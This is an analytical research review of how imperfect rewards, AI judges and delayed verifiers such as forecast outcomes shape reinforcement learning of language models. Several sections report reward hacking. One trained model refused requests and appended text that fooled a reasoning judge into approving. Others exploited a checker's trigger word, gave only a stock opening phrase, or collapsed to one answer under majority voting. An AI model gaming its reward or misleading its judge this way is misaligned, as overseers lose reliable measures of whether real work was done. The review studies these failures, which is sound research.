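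An experiment tested the idea on short computer programs, whose true quality is easy to measure by running them. One judge ran each program and counted how many of eight test cases it got right. The other was a simple statistical model trained to predict this score from the symbols in the program. With one candidate to choose from, both judges' picks had a true score of 0.08. With 2,048 candidates, the pick of the judge that ran the programs scored 0.83. The learned judge's picks were best at around 512 candidates, then fell to 0.10.

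They then repeated the work on a larger scale, with pass marks set in advance, and three of their claims failed:

- The formula N^(1/ρ²) overstated the number of candidates needed by 8 to 24 times.
- The correlation didn't predict how much of a perfect judge's result an imperfect judge would get. A learned judge with a correlation of about 0.50 got only 32% of it. In a separate test, AI judges with a correlation of about 0.12 got 74%, because they were good at picking out the best answers even though their scores were a poor guide overall.
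- The weak judge didn't collapse. Its true score levelled off at about 0.19, and a stronger learned judge was still improving at 4,096 candidates.

The simple model is therefore a rough guide at best, but it correctly predicts that better judges make better use of extra candidates, as they did in every test.

The experiments also show that a judge can overrate answers that weren't written to fool it. When the researchers asked a language model to write subtly wrong code that would look right, most of the code was right, and the judge underrated it by 0.21 on average. But when they took 32 honest attempts at each problem and picked the one the judge overrated most, the average overrating was 0.53. Optimization tends to find such answers because it selects for high scores.

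In their last experiment, they used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train a small language model on simple Python problems for 400 steps, with a different source of reward in each of four runs. The first run used a fixed reward model. In the second and third, they retrained the same reward model every 25 steps on 10% of the recent attempts, which were labeled by an AI judge in one run and by actual tests in the other. The fourth run used actual tests for every attempt.

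| Source of the reward | Final score from that source | Final true score | Highest true score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Reward model retrained on an AI judge's labels | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Reward model retrained on actual test results | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Actual tests every time | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

With the fixed reward model, the language model ended up writing very short, useless programs that the reward model scored highly. Retraining the reward model on actual results prevented most of the damage with about a tenth of the testing. An AI judge's labels helped less, because the judge's errors went into the reward model. There was only one run of each kind, and the reward model was deliberately crude. Even the run with actual tests ended well below its peak, so overoptimization wasn't the only thing that lowered scores.

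If the result holds more widely, a developer may need only a steady supply of true outcomes for some attempts, rather than a verifier for every attempt. Resolved forecasts could provide such outcomes, though slowly. However, a developer couldn't have used the reward model's errors on the checked attempts to tell when the gap between the reward and true quality was large.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

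Other experiments seem to show that a reward can be wrong quite often without doing much harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they sometimes swapped every pass and failure across a whole group of attempts at the same problem.

With correct results, the model scored 0.890. Its score was within one percentage point of that with 20% of the groups reversed and within about two with 30%, but much lower with 40%. The tests used only 90 problems, and the uncertainty at 20% allows for a loss of up to 2.9 points.

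This works because of how GRPO calculates advantages. Reversing the results for a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so if this happens with probability p, the average update is 1 − 2p times the correct one. When 20% of groups are reversed, the average update is 60% as large but still points in the right direction. At 50%, the right and wrong updates cancel. Other patterns of error did more harm. The final score was 0.852 when 10% of individual test results were wrong, compared with 0.883 when 10% of whole groups were reversed.

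Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. A judge with 30 billion parameters worked well, and the model's best score was 0.871. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the score rose from 0.487 before training to a peak of 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's ratings kept rising. Unlike the artificial errors, this judge's mistakes depended on what the model wrote.

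In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of mistakes in judging answers and conclude that the pattern of the mistakes matters more than their rate. Errors are random if every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted and every right answer is equally likely to be rejected. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones at random. Right answers then have a 90% chance of a reward and wrong ones a 20% chance, so the difference between those chances is 70% of what it would be with a perfect judge. Random errors mostly slow training, although the model may also end up worse if the number of training steps is limited.

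An error in the reward is exploitable if the model can learn to produce whatever triggers it. In one study, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word. The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a checker that lacked this fault. When the trick worked only half the time, the model didn't learn it. In another study, a judge tended to approve answers that consisted only of a stock opening phrase, and eventually 94% of the model's answers contained nothing else.

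Majority voting can be exploited because it rewards agreement whether or not the shared answer is right. Shafayat and colleagues found that, at first, training with this reward worked almost as well as training on the real answers. But on their hardest set of problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By the end, the model was giving nearly the same final answer to every problem, which earned it an almost perfect reward.

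The distinction between random and exploitable errors explains most of the apparent conflict between Plesner and colleagues' main result and the collapses elsewhere. It also makes a judge's accuracy on a fixed test a poor guide to how safe the judge is to train against. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges at most 81% accurate made a model worse and judges at least 92% accurate improved it. But that accuracy was measured on answers that existed before training, and a model that trains against the judge will write different ones.

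Using several AI judges, or retraining one on the tricks that fooled it, helps only partly. Several judges add less than their number suggests because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, nine leading AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. In another, developers retrained a judge on the tricks that had fooled it, which reduced its wrong acceptances during training from 655 to 42 on average, but a new search still found tricks that worked between 9% and 31% of the time.

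A rubric can also be wrong even when the judge applies it perfectly. In a study of medical rubrics, a strong judge kept crediting answers accurately throughout training, but AI judges that didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of the prompts. The model had learned to satisfy a rubric that left out things that make an answer good.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics.

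### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that reasons about an answer before rating it should be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* by treating a large AI judge's ratings as the truth, much as Gao and colleagues had done. They trained smaller judges to match those ratings, some with written reasoning and some without, and then used the smaller judges to train language models.

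The judges that didn't reason failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the language models eventually got the highest possible rating from the judge they trained with, while the large judge rated them lower and lower. Training with a larger judge only delayed this. Giving a judge a rubric made it agree with the large judge more often but didn't prevent the problem.

With reasoning judges, the large judge's ratings also kept rising. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that one of the trained models had learned to refuse the request and then add text that misled the judge into approving of the refusal. All 100 answers they inspected did this. Rewriting the large judge's instructions to guard against the trick didn't stop it.

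The trick also worked on a different AI judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, this judge rated the model's output above the benchmark's baseline about 90% of the time. That put the model, which has only 8 billion parameters, ahead of several much stronger ones.

The judges' accuracy before training didn't predict these results. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the large judge, a judge with 14 billion parameters that didn't reason scored 88, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 86. Yet training against the reasoning judge produced a language model that the large judge rated far higher. The reasoning judge had learned from the large judge's written reasoning as well as its ratings, and the advantage disappeared when it learned from the ratings alone. By copying the large judge so closely, it may also have copied its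 weaknesses, which would have let the language model discover them without training against the large judge itself.

This is a serious problem for research on substitute rewards, because most of it uses AI judges to measure success. When both the reward and the test come from AI judges, a high score may only show that the two share a weakness. Motwani and colleagues' result is more credible because people read the stories.

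### Can a judge at human level train a model past human level?

Simonds and colleagues have the most direct evidence that a model can surpass its judge. GPT-4o solved 42% of the problems on the qualifying exam for a university integration contest. They used it as the judge to train a different model that already solved 50%, and that model's score rose to 67%. The model was still improving when they stopped training because of the cost.

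So a judge doesn't have to be better than the model at doing the task. But integration may be unusually favourable, because you can check a proposed answer by differentiating it, which is much more routine than integrating. GPT-4o was probably far better at checking these answers than you would expect from its own exam score. People may not have such an easy check when they judge answers about strategy or ethics.

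The correlation model gives a rough idea of how far a mediocre judge could take an AI model. Suppose the AI's business plans are as good as experts' plans on average and vary as much, and that people's ratings of plans have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. If people chose the plan they rated highest out of 4,096, it would be about 1.8 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 96% of experts' plans. The best plan in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above average, and these judges would need to choose from more than a billion plans to match it. So selection alone could produce plans well above the typical expert's but not above the best experts'.

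Reinforcement learning can go further, because it makes good plans typical and then selects among the new plans. The gains would keep adding up if the judge's accuracy stayed the same, but it would probably fall. Once all the obvious mistakes are gone, the remaining differences between plans are likely to be hard for people to judge. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* provides weak evidence for this, since most of the weaker AI judge's loss of accuracy under heavy selection came from the hardest third of the problems.

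People could keep rating new answers during training, which would correct the mistakes they notice but not a mistaken belief that all the raters share. Giving the raters more time, better tools or a debate to judge might help correct such a belief, and so might telling them how earlier decisions turned out.

None of these experiments used human judges and then measured whether the model surpassed them. Chess would allow a fairly clean test. Club players could rate a model's moves without computer help, and training could use only their ratings. Games against stronger opponents would then show whether the model had become better than the club players.

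## Does training on checkable tasks improve judgment on the rest?

A developer who doesn't trust any substitute reward can train a model on mathematics and code and hope that the skills carry over to other tasks, as Amodei expects they will. On the verifier-limit view, only a little will carry over. Experiments can measure carry-over from mathematics to conversation fairly well. Carry-over to expert judgment is much harder to measure, and the best evidence so far comes from programmers who review AI-written code and mathematicians who work with AI.

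### One recipe, different rewards

Comparisons of RLVR with RLHF usually change the tasks and the source of the score together. Yin and colleagues varied them separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model, with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each. Some copies got competition mathematics problems, some got questions with known answers from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), and some got ordinary requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The score came either from a verifier that compared the final answer with the known one, or from a reward model without access to the known answer.

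They then tested every copy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. To test conversation, they used AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 requests. The win rate includes a correction for length because AI judges tend to rate longer answers higher.

| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval win rate |
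|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Ordinary requests, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics raised the win rate in conversation by more than 25 percentage points, although nothing in the training rewarded good conversation. But the gain soon levelled off. The win rate was 27.2% a third of the way through training, 29.7% at two thirds and 29.9% at the end. Another team trained a model of the same size on 46 times as many checkable questions, and it reached only 30.3%, so more of them probably wouldn't have helped much. The copy that trained on ordinary requests was still improving when training stopped.

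In the other direction, the copy trained on ordinary requests did almost as well on MATH500 as the copy trained on mathematics with a verifier, though only 4.4% of the ordinary requests were about mathematics. The verifier-trained copy kept a small lead on the harder AIME problems, at 14.3% against 11.7%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may contain some knowledge of what correct reasoning looks like. Just 1,000 ordinary requests produced most of the gain, raising the MATH500 score to 76.4%, so the training seems to have drawn out mathematical ability the model already had more than it taught new mathematics.

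### Learning to answer, or learning to judge?

A base model continues text, so it can lose to GPT-4 Turbo for reasons other than missing knowledge. On Arena-Hard, a second test of open-ended requests, the base model hit the length limit before finishing 25.6% of its answers, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training. A model that learns to answer the question and stop will win many more comparisons even if it learns nothing else, and this may explain a good part of the rise from 4.3% to 29.9%.

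Another experiment by Yin and colleagues supports this explanation. They repeated the training on a small Llama model whose developer had already trained it to follow instructions. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its win rate from 20.8% to only 23.3%, while training on ordinary requests with the reward model raised it to 35.1%. The gain from mathematics was therefore about 17% of the gain from ordinary requests, compared with 45% for the base model in the table and 43% for a base model twice its size. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama model also improved little at mathematics (its MATH500 score rose from 43.6% to 46.8%), so there was less improvement to carry over.

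Practising mathematics first also did not help a model get more out of conversation training, though you would expect it to if mathematics taught habits that help in conversation. The copy trained on mathematics and then on ordinary requests finished with a win rate of 48.8%, well below the 61.2% from ordinary requests alone, though the two were about level on Arena-Hard. When mathematics training came second, it lowered the win rate from 61.2% to 52.2%. These are single runs, but when Yin and colleagues repeated a different run, its win rate changed by only 1.5 points.

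The exact percentages depend heavily on which model is the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same models, the win rate after mathematics training was 8.9% instead of 29.9%, and the rate after training on ordinary requests was 21.9% instead of 61.2%. Training on ordinary requests still did better, but it had an advantage because its reward model predicts which answers people like, which is close to what the test measures.

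None of these scores comes close to measuring expert judgment. A model that gives a complete and friendly answer about hotels in Hong Kong may still give bad advice on a merger. The models were also small, and they answered in one turn without extended reasoning. Amodei's argument concerns much larger models trained on many kinds of task, and better working habits would matter most in long pieces of work. The experiment is therefore good evidence that practice on mathematics alone isn't enough, but weak evidence about broader practice.

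### Gains on some tasks, losses on others

Other experiments found that training on mathematics can make a model worse at tasks it didn't practise. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* tested models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as medicine, code and planning, and on tasks that need less reasoning, such as following instructions. Models trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at the last group, while those trained by reinforcement learning did better. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning did less damage than imitation, but that its gains outside mathematics were limited.

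The results also depend on the model, so a developer can't assume that carry-over seen in one model will appear in another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other declined. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help on every other task.

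Some of the carry-over increased the number of problems the model could solve, as well as its reliability. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that Qwen hadn't trained on and that its base version rarely solved, mathematics training raised the success rate on one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On most tasks, though, and especially in mathematics, the trained models solved fewer problems than their base models when both had 1,024 attempts.

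To find out why, Cheng and colleagues looked at how Qwen approached 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different approaches it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet about one in eight of the trained model's answers took an approach that hadn't appeared in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. They conclude that training changes which approach a model chooses, and that the new preference spreads to questions the model treats as similar.

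In their simplified mathematical model, the probability of choosing approach z on a new question follows this rule, shown here for a single training question:

new probability of z ∝ old probability of z × r(z)^c

Here r(z) is the factor by which training changed the probability of approach z on the training question, and c measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two questions are. Suppose a model was equally likely to calculate an exact answer or weigh rough considerations, and mathematics training raised the probability of calculating to 90%. Then r is 1.8 for calculating and 0.2 for weighing. Suppose also that, before training, the model calculated 30% of the time on a business question and weighed considerations 70% of the time. If c is 0.5, the new weights are 0.3 × √1.8, or about 0.40, and 0.7 × √0.2, or about 0.31, so the model now calculates 56% of the time.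 This is an improvement if calculation is the right approach, but if the question has no exact answer, the model now takes the right approach only 44% of the time, down from 70%.

The business question is made up, and real models are much messier than the linear model used in the proof. But the rule explains how the same training can help with one task and hurt another. It also suggests a risk for judgment, since a model with a lot of practice on problems that have exact answers may treat other problems as if they had exact answers too.

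*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) makes a similar distinction between choosing an approach and carrying it out. Two models trained only on made-up checkable tasks both improved at mathematics on average. One was better at long mechanical calculation, and the other chose better approaches to the harder problems. The paper concludes that a preference for a kind of approach transfers to other subjects, but that a model still needs practice in a subject to use the approach well there. If this also holds outside mathematics, a model could learn from proofs to look for the weakest point in an argument and still be bad at finding the weakest point in a business plan.

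### Code that passes its tests

In programming, the same code can go through both automatic tests and human review. Tests check what the code does, but a project's maintainers also care whether others can read it, whether it fits the rest of the project and whether it will cause trouble later.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) made this comparison on 18 real tasks. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed agents' work by hand to judge whether a project could accept it without much more effort. The early-2025 agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood, because of problems such as thin testing or poor formatting.

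Four maintainers of three well-known open-source projects later reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written to fix reported problems, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Most of these changes had passed the automatic tests. Because maintainers can be inconsistent, they also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and they approved only 68% of those. Even after an adjustment for this, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed. Style was one reason, but some changes broke other code or didn't fix the problem, and the tests had missed these errors.

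The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after review. Better instructions might therefore close much of the gap. The newest agent in the study also dates from late 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have become more capable and harder to measure.

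For carry-over, it matters more whether the maintainers' approval rate and the test score rise together. Both rose from one generation of agents to the next. The approval rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5), but among the best models of their time the difference was only 4 points (standard error 12), so the gap may or may not be growing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the tests didn't measure. That improvement could be carry-over, or Anthropic could have rewarded good style directly.

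The gap was smaller in *SecProbe* (2026), which tested agents on repairing security holes. An expert reviewed 100 repairs that had passed the tests and judged 8 of them incomplete. The expert assessed whether each repair fully met the security requirement, which is a narrower question than the maintainers considered and close to what the tests were designed to check. Test scores are a better guide to human judgment when the judgment is about something the tests were designed to detect.

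### Proving theorems and choosing questions

Mathematics is a good place to look for whether training on checkable tasks improves judgment on the rest, because mathematicians use the same knowledge to prove theorems and to decide which questions and definitions are worthwhile. Lean can check the proofs, but no program can check those decisions. In 2026, language models helped solve some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, as Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*. If skill at proving leads to good judgment, the same models should also be good at deciding what to prove.

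In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis, a former research mathematician, gives an example of how much the skill of proving theorems can differ from the skill of conceiving them. Bessis ranks one theorem from an unpublished paper as a personal second best, and says it was "shockingly easy to prove". The hard part was suspecting that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Those definitions later helped Bessis settle a well-known conjecture, which brought far more recognition.

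Mathematicians who wrote about AI in autumn 2026 mostly thought it was weaker at the parts of their work that are hard to check, though they didn't treat the gap as fixed. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, writes that AI systems "arguably underperform us at theory-building, asking questions, exposition", but thinks it would be unwise for mathematicians to build their careers on that. Freedman (2026), in *Mathematicians*, says that AI excels at tidying up loose ends and advises people to work on the largest problems and invent useful variants of them. dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, says that AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours, but reports being only about 50% more productive because AI is still "pretty bad" at some steps. A 50% gain means that the same work takes two thirds of the time, so if the steps that AI does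 well now take almost no time, they used to take about a third of it.

Others expect the difference to disappear. Baker's *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) agrees that solving problems is a small part of mathematicians' work compared with finding good definitions and building theories, but predicts that AI will soon be at least as creative as the most creative people. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) warns that anyone who hopes AI can't pose problems or build theories will be disappointed.

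These accounts are only moderately good evidence. They come from a handful of people, most of whom have spent their careers on the skills they are judging, and who mostly used public models weaker than the laboratories' own. The accounts also don't show why AI lags. One explanation is the lack of a verifier. Another is that the laboratories have mostly asked their models to solve famous problems, because everyone can see when that succeeds. A fairer test would have models and mathematicians propose research questions, let experts rank them without knowing the source, and check a few years later which questions had led to useful research.

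Mathematicians themselves used proofs as a substitute reward. According to Windows on Theory, they have prized open problems partly because solving one is the easiest way to show that work is new and interesting. Bessis writes that solving a big conjecture used to prove that someone had made a conceptual advance. The link held because people could rarely solve such problems without new ideas. AI can now solve some of them by combining known methods at great length, so a solution is weaker evidence of a new idea. This resembles what happens to a reward model under heavy optimization, although nobody trained the AI to fool mathematicians.

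Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that importance in mathematics is a human judgment, so a machine can help people explore questions but can't decide what matters to them. If that is right, "better than human" has no clear meaning when the task is to say what people should value. The phrase does make sense for predicting which definition mathematicians will still be using in 20 years, although they would have to wait that long to check the prediction.

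## Forecasting: answers that arrive late

Nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known, which is why Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, puts forecasting in a "gray zone of verifiability". Once the outcome is known, it can serve as what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward, so experts' mistakes needn't limit what a model learns from it.

### Turning past events into training problems

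*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on old questions about events that resolved after its original training text ended, so that it would not already know the answers. The researchers froze a news archive at a chosen date and generated yes-or-no questions about later events. The model in training saw only articles published by that date, reasoned about them and gave a probability. A separate, fixed model with access to later news looked up whether the event had happened. The probability's score against that outcome was the reward for GRPO.

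The separate model isn't shown the forecast, so the model in training can't influence its verdict with persuasive writing, as it might with an AI judge. Systematic mistakes by the separate model, such as recording "no" whenever it finds no news coverage, could still reinforce a bad habit. Turtel and colleagues tried to limit such mistakes by discarding events whose outcome the separate model couldn't establish with high confidence.

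### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong by itself, so training needs a score that works for probabilities. The most common one is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If an event has a true chance of 0.7, the possible reports compare like this:

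| Reported probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

When an event's true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.9 instead lowers the penalty a little if the event happens and raises it a lot if it doesn't. The expected penalty is 0.21, which comes from unavoidable chance, plus the square of the distance between the report and 0.7. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting your true probability gives the best expected score. Some other scores that look reasonable don't have this property. If the penalty were just the distance between the report and the outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so training would teach a model to exaggerate.

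Turtel and colleagues used another proper scoring rule, the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event doesn't happen, forecasting it at 99% instead of 90% raises the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the log penalty from 2.3 to 4.6.

Standard GRPO can undermine a proper scoring rule because it divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, and a model forecasts 0.7 once and 0.8 once. The 0.8 forecast scores better by 0.05 if the event happens and worse by 0.15 if it doesn't, so the 0.7 forecast scores better by 0.01 on average. But after dividing by the standard deviation, the better forecast gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one gets −1, whatever the size of the gap. Training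 then favours the 0.8 forecast, because it gets +1 seven times out of ten. The same thing happens with forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9, so the model's forecasts drift towards certainty.

Trainers fix this by subtracting the group's average and leaving out the division. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this keeps the average update pointing in the right direction. It also shows that on questions with several possible outcomes, the division can exaggerate the probabilities, flatten them, or move them between outcomes. In experiments on otherwise identical models, the division made both the Brier score and the log score steadily worse. Models trained with and without it picked the right outcome about equally often, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

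### What training on resolved questions achieves

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions. They tested it on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247, about what always answering 50% would give, to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211 without the training. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model gave 0.239, so averaging out random variation doesn't explain the whole improvement.

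Some of the improvement may have been easy, though. About 70% of the yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve "no". If that was also true of these 293, a forecaster who gave every question a 30% chance of "yes" would have scored 0.21, much better than the untrained model. The trained model did better still, so it probably learned more than how often the answer is "no".

Yes-or-no questions are also flawed as training problems because bad reasoning gets the right answer about half the time. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) therefore uses questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, where a lucky guess is much less likely. Language models wrote about 745,000 candidate questions from 248,000 news articles, and filtering left about 52,000.

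The model had to give an answer and the probability that the answer was right, and the reward affected how often it answered "Unknown". One version of the Brier score gives 0 for an answer with zero confidence. With this reward, a model whose best guess has a 10% chance of being right gains only 0.01 on average by offering it, and a model trained this way answered "Unknown" to about 40% of the questions. Chandak and colleagues added a full point for a right answer, which raises the average gain from that guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still does best by reporting its confidence honestly.

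Training made a model with only 8 billion parameters competitive with much larger ones on 302 new questions from May to August 2025. It also made the model better at judging how likely its answers were to be right on tests of factual knowledge and science that weren't part of its training. However, training only on open-ended questions didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so skill didn't carry over reliably even from one kind of forecasting to another. The final model was trained on both kinds of question.

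In these two studies the articles came with the question, but Ye and colleagues let the model search a dated news archive. They had it forecast each event on several dates before the outcome, which turned 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket into 3,965 training problems. A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents on the dollar implies a chance of about 70%. On new questions, the Brier score of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771, so the model was barely better than that before this training. On a second benchmark its score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. These scores add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so you can't compare them with the yes-or-no scores above.

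The extra dates helped a good deal. A copy of the model that saw each event on only one date reached 0.668. The trained model was still well behind the crowd's forecasts. On a typical question, it gave the actual outcome about two thirds as much probability as the crowd did, up from about half before training.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also put search inside the training loop, using 2,113 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. Their trained model has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. It scored 0.254 on 265 new questions, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, which scored 0.256, and at about 5% of the cost. Training reduced the model's calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, by 31%. The trained model also searched less, 2.25 times per question instead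 of 3.8.

A forecaster who always said 50% would have scored 0.25 and beaten both models, which makes the comparison with Claude less impressive. The questions were hard by design, with market prices between 10% and 90%, but the market still scored 0.189. When Afifi and colleagues showed the models the market price, every model's score improved by 0.04 to 0.075, several times as much as any gain from training in the study. Even then, none reliably beat the market.

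Training on outcomes clearly helps small and medium-sized models, mostly by making their probabilities better calibrated. None of the four studies shows a trained model forecasting better than the best people or markets.

### How AI compares with the best forecasters

The strongest AI forecasters are much better than the models in those studies. Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. It picks the bots by their results on other questions, and each team's forecast combines those of its members. The professionals' forecasts stay hidden so the bots can't copy them. For a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability), so 0 means a tie and a negative number means the professionals did better.

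| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. In mid-2025 Metaculus found the professionals' lead highly significant (p = 0.00001), and there was no sign that the bots were catching up. A year later the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points (p = 0.935), according to Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A gap at least that large would be very common even if the two teams were equally good. These figures imply a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so either team could still have a modest lead.

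The best individual people still forecast better than the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team doesn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, because the weaker bots made the combined forecast worse.

A second comparison, ForecastBench, gives a similar result. It tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, including the leading system, from Cassi AI (p = 0.41). For the first time, an AI system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which often need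 more judgment than questions about share prices or economic statistics.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, disputes how much this shows. Its *Not So Fast* says that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are mostly a matter of looking up data. It also says that nobody has ruled out copying from market prices, since an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this adjustment gets less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

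The Metaculus result is stronger evidence because both teams answered the same questions at about the same time. Some forecasters have also changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (August 2026) withdrew an earlier judgment that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, though de Neufville has also been working with an AI forecasting company. The best AI systems seem about as good as the best human teams on questions that resolve within months, but nobody has yet shown that they are clearly better.

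### Forecasting practice or better models?

This progress would count strongly against the verifier-limit view if it came from general reasoning ability that carried over to forecasting. If it came from training on resolved questions, it would show that a late verifier can provide much of the benefit of an immediate one. The evidence suggests that general improvements have mattered more so far.

Seven of the top ten bot makers in the spring tournament were hobbyists, who are unlikely to have trained large models of their own. Among the makers outside Metaculus who answered a survey, the ten with the best results all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later version. Metaculus also ran eight models at two levels of reasoning effort, and all eight did better at the higher level. The software around the model has also become more important. In mid-2025 a simple bot with one standard prompt came second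 out of 96, but in spring 2026 the best such bot came 18th out of 173. Cassi's system uses such software to break a question into smaller ones, search for recent information and combine forecasts from several models.

Ye and colleagues measured some of these effects separately. They saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air had found before and after its training, then gave both sets to several models that couldn't search for anything else.

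| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained to forecast | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Having news articles rather than none improved the Brier score by 0.10 or more, while better searching added only 0.01 to 0.02. With the same articles, training GLM-4.5-Air to forecast improved its score by about 0.06, almost as much as the 0.07 to 0.08 gained by switching to GPT-5.6 Terra, a considerably stronger general model.

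Training may also help more when a model has relevant information. Afifi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jeen's team in which training raised a model's score by 7 points with research notes for each question, but by 3 points without them.

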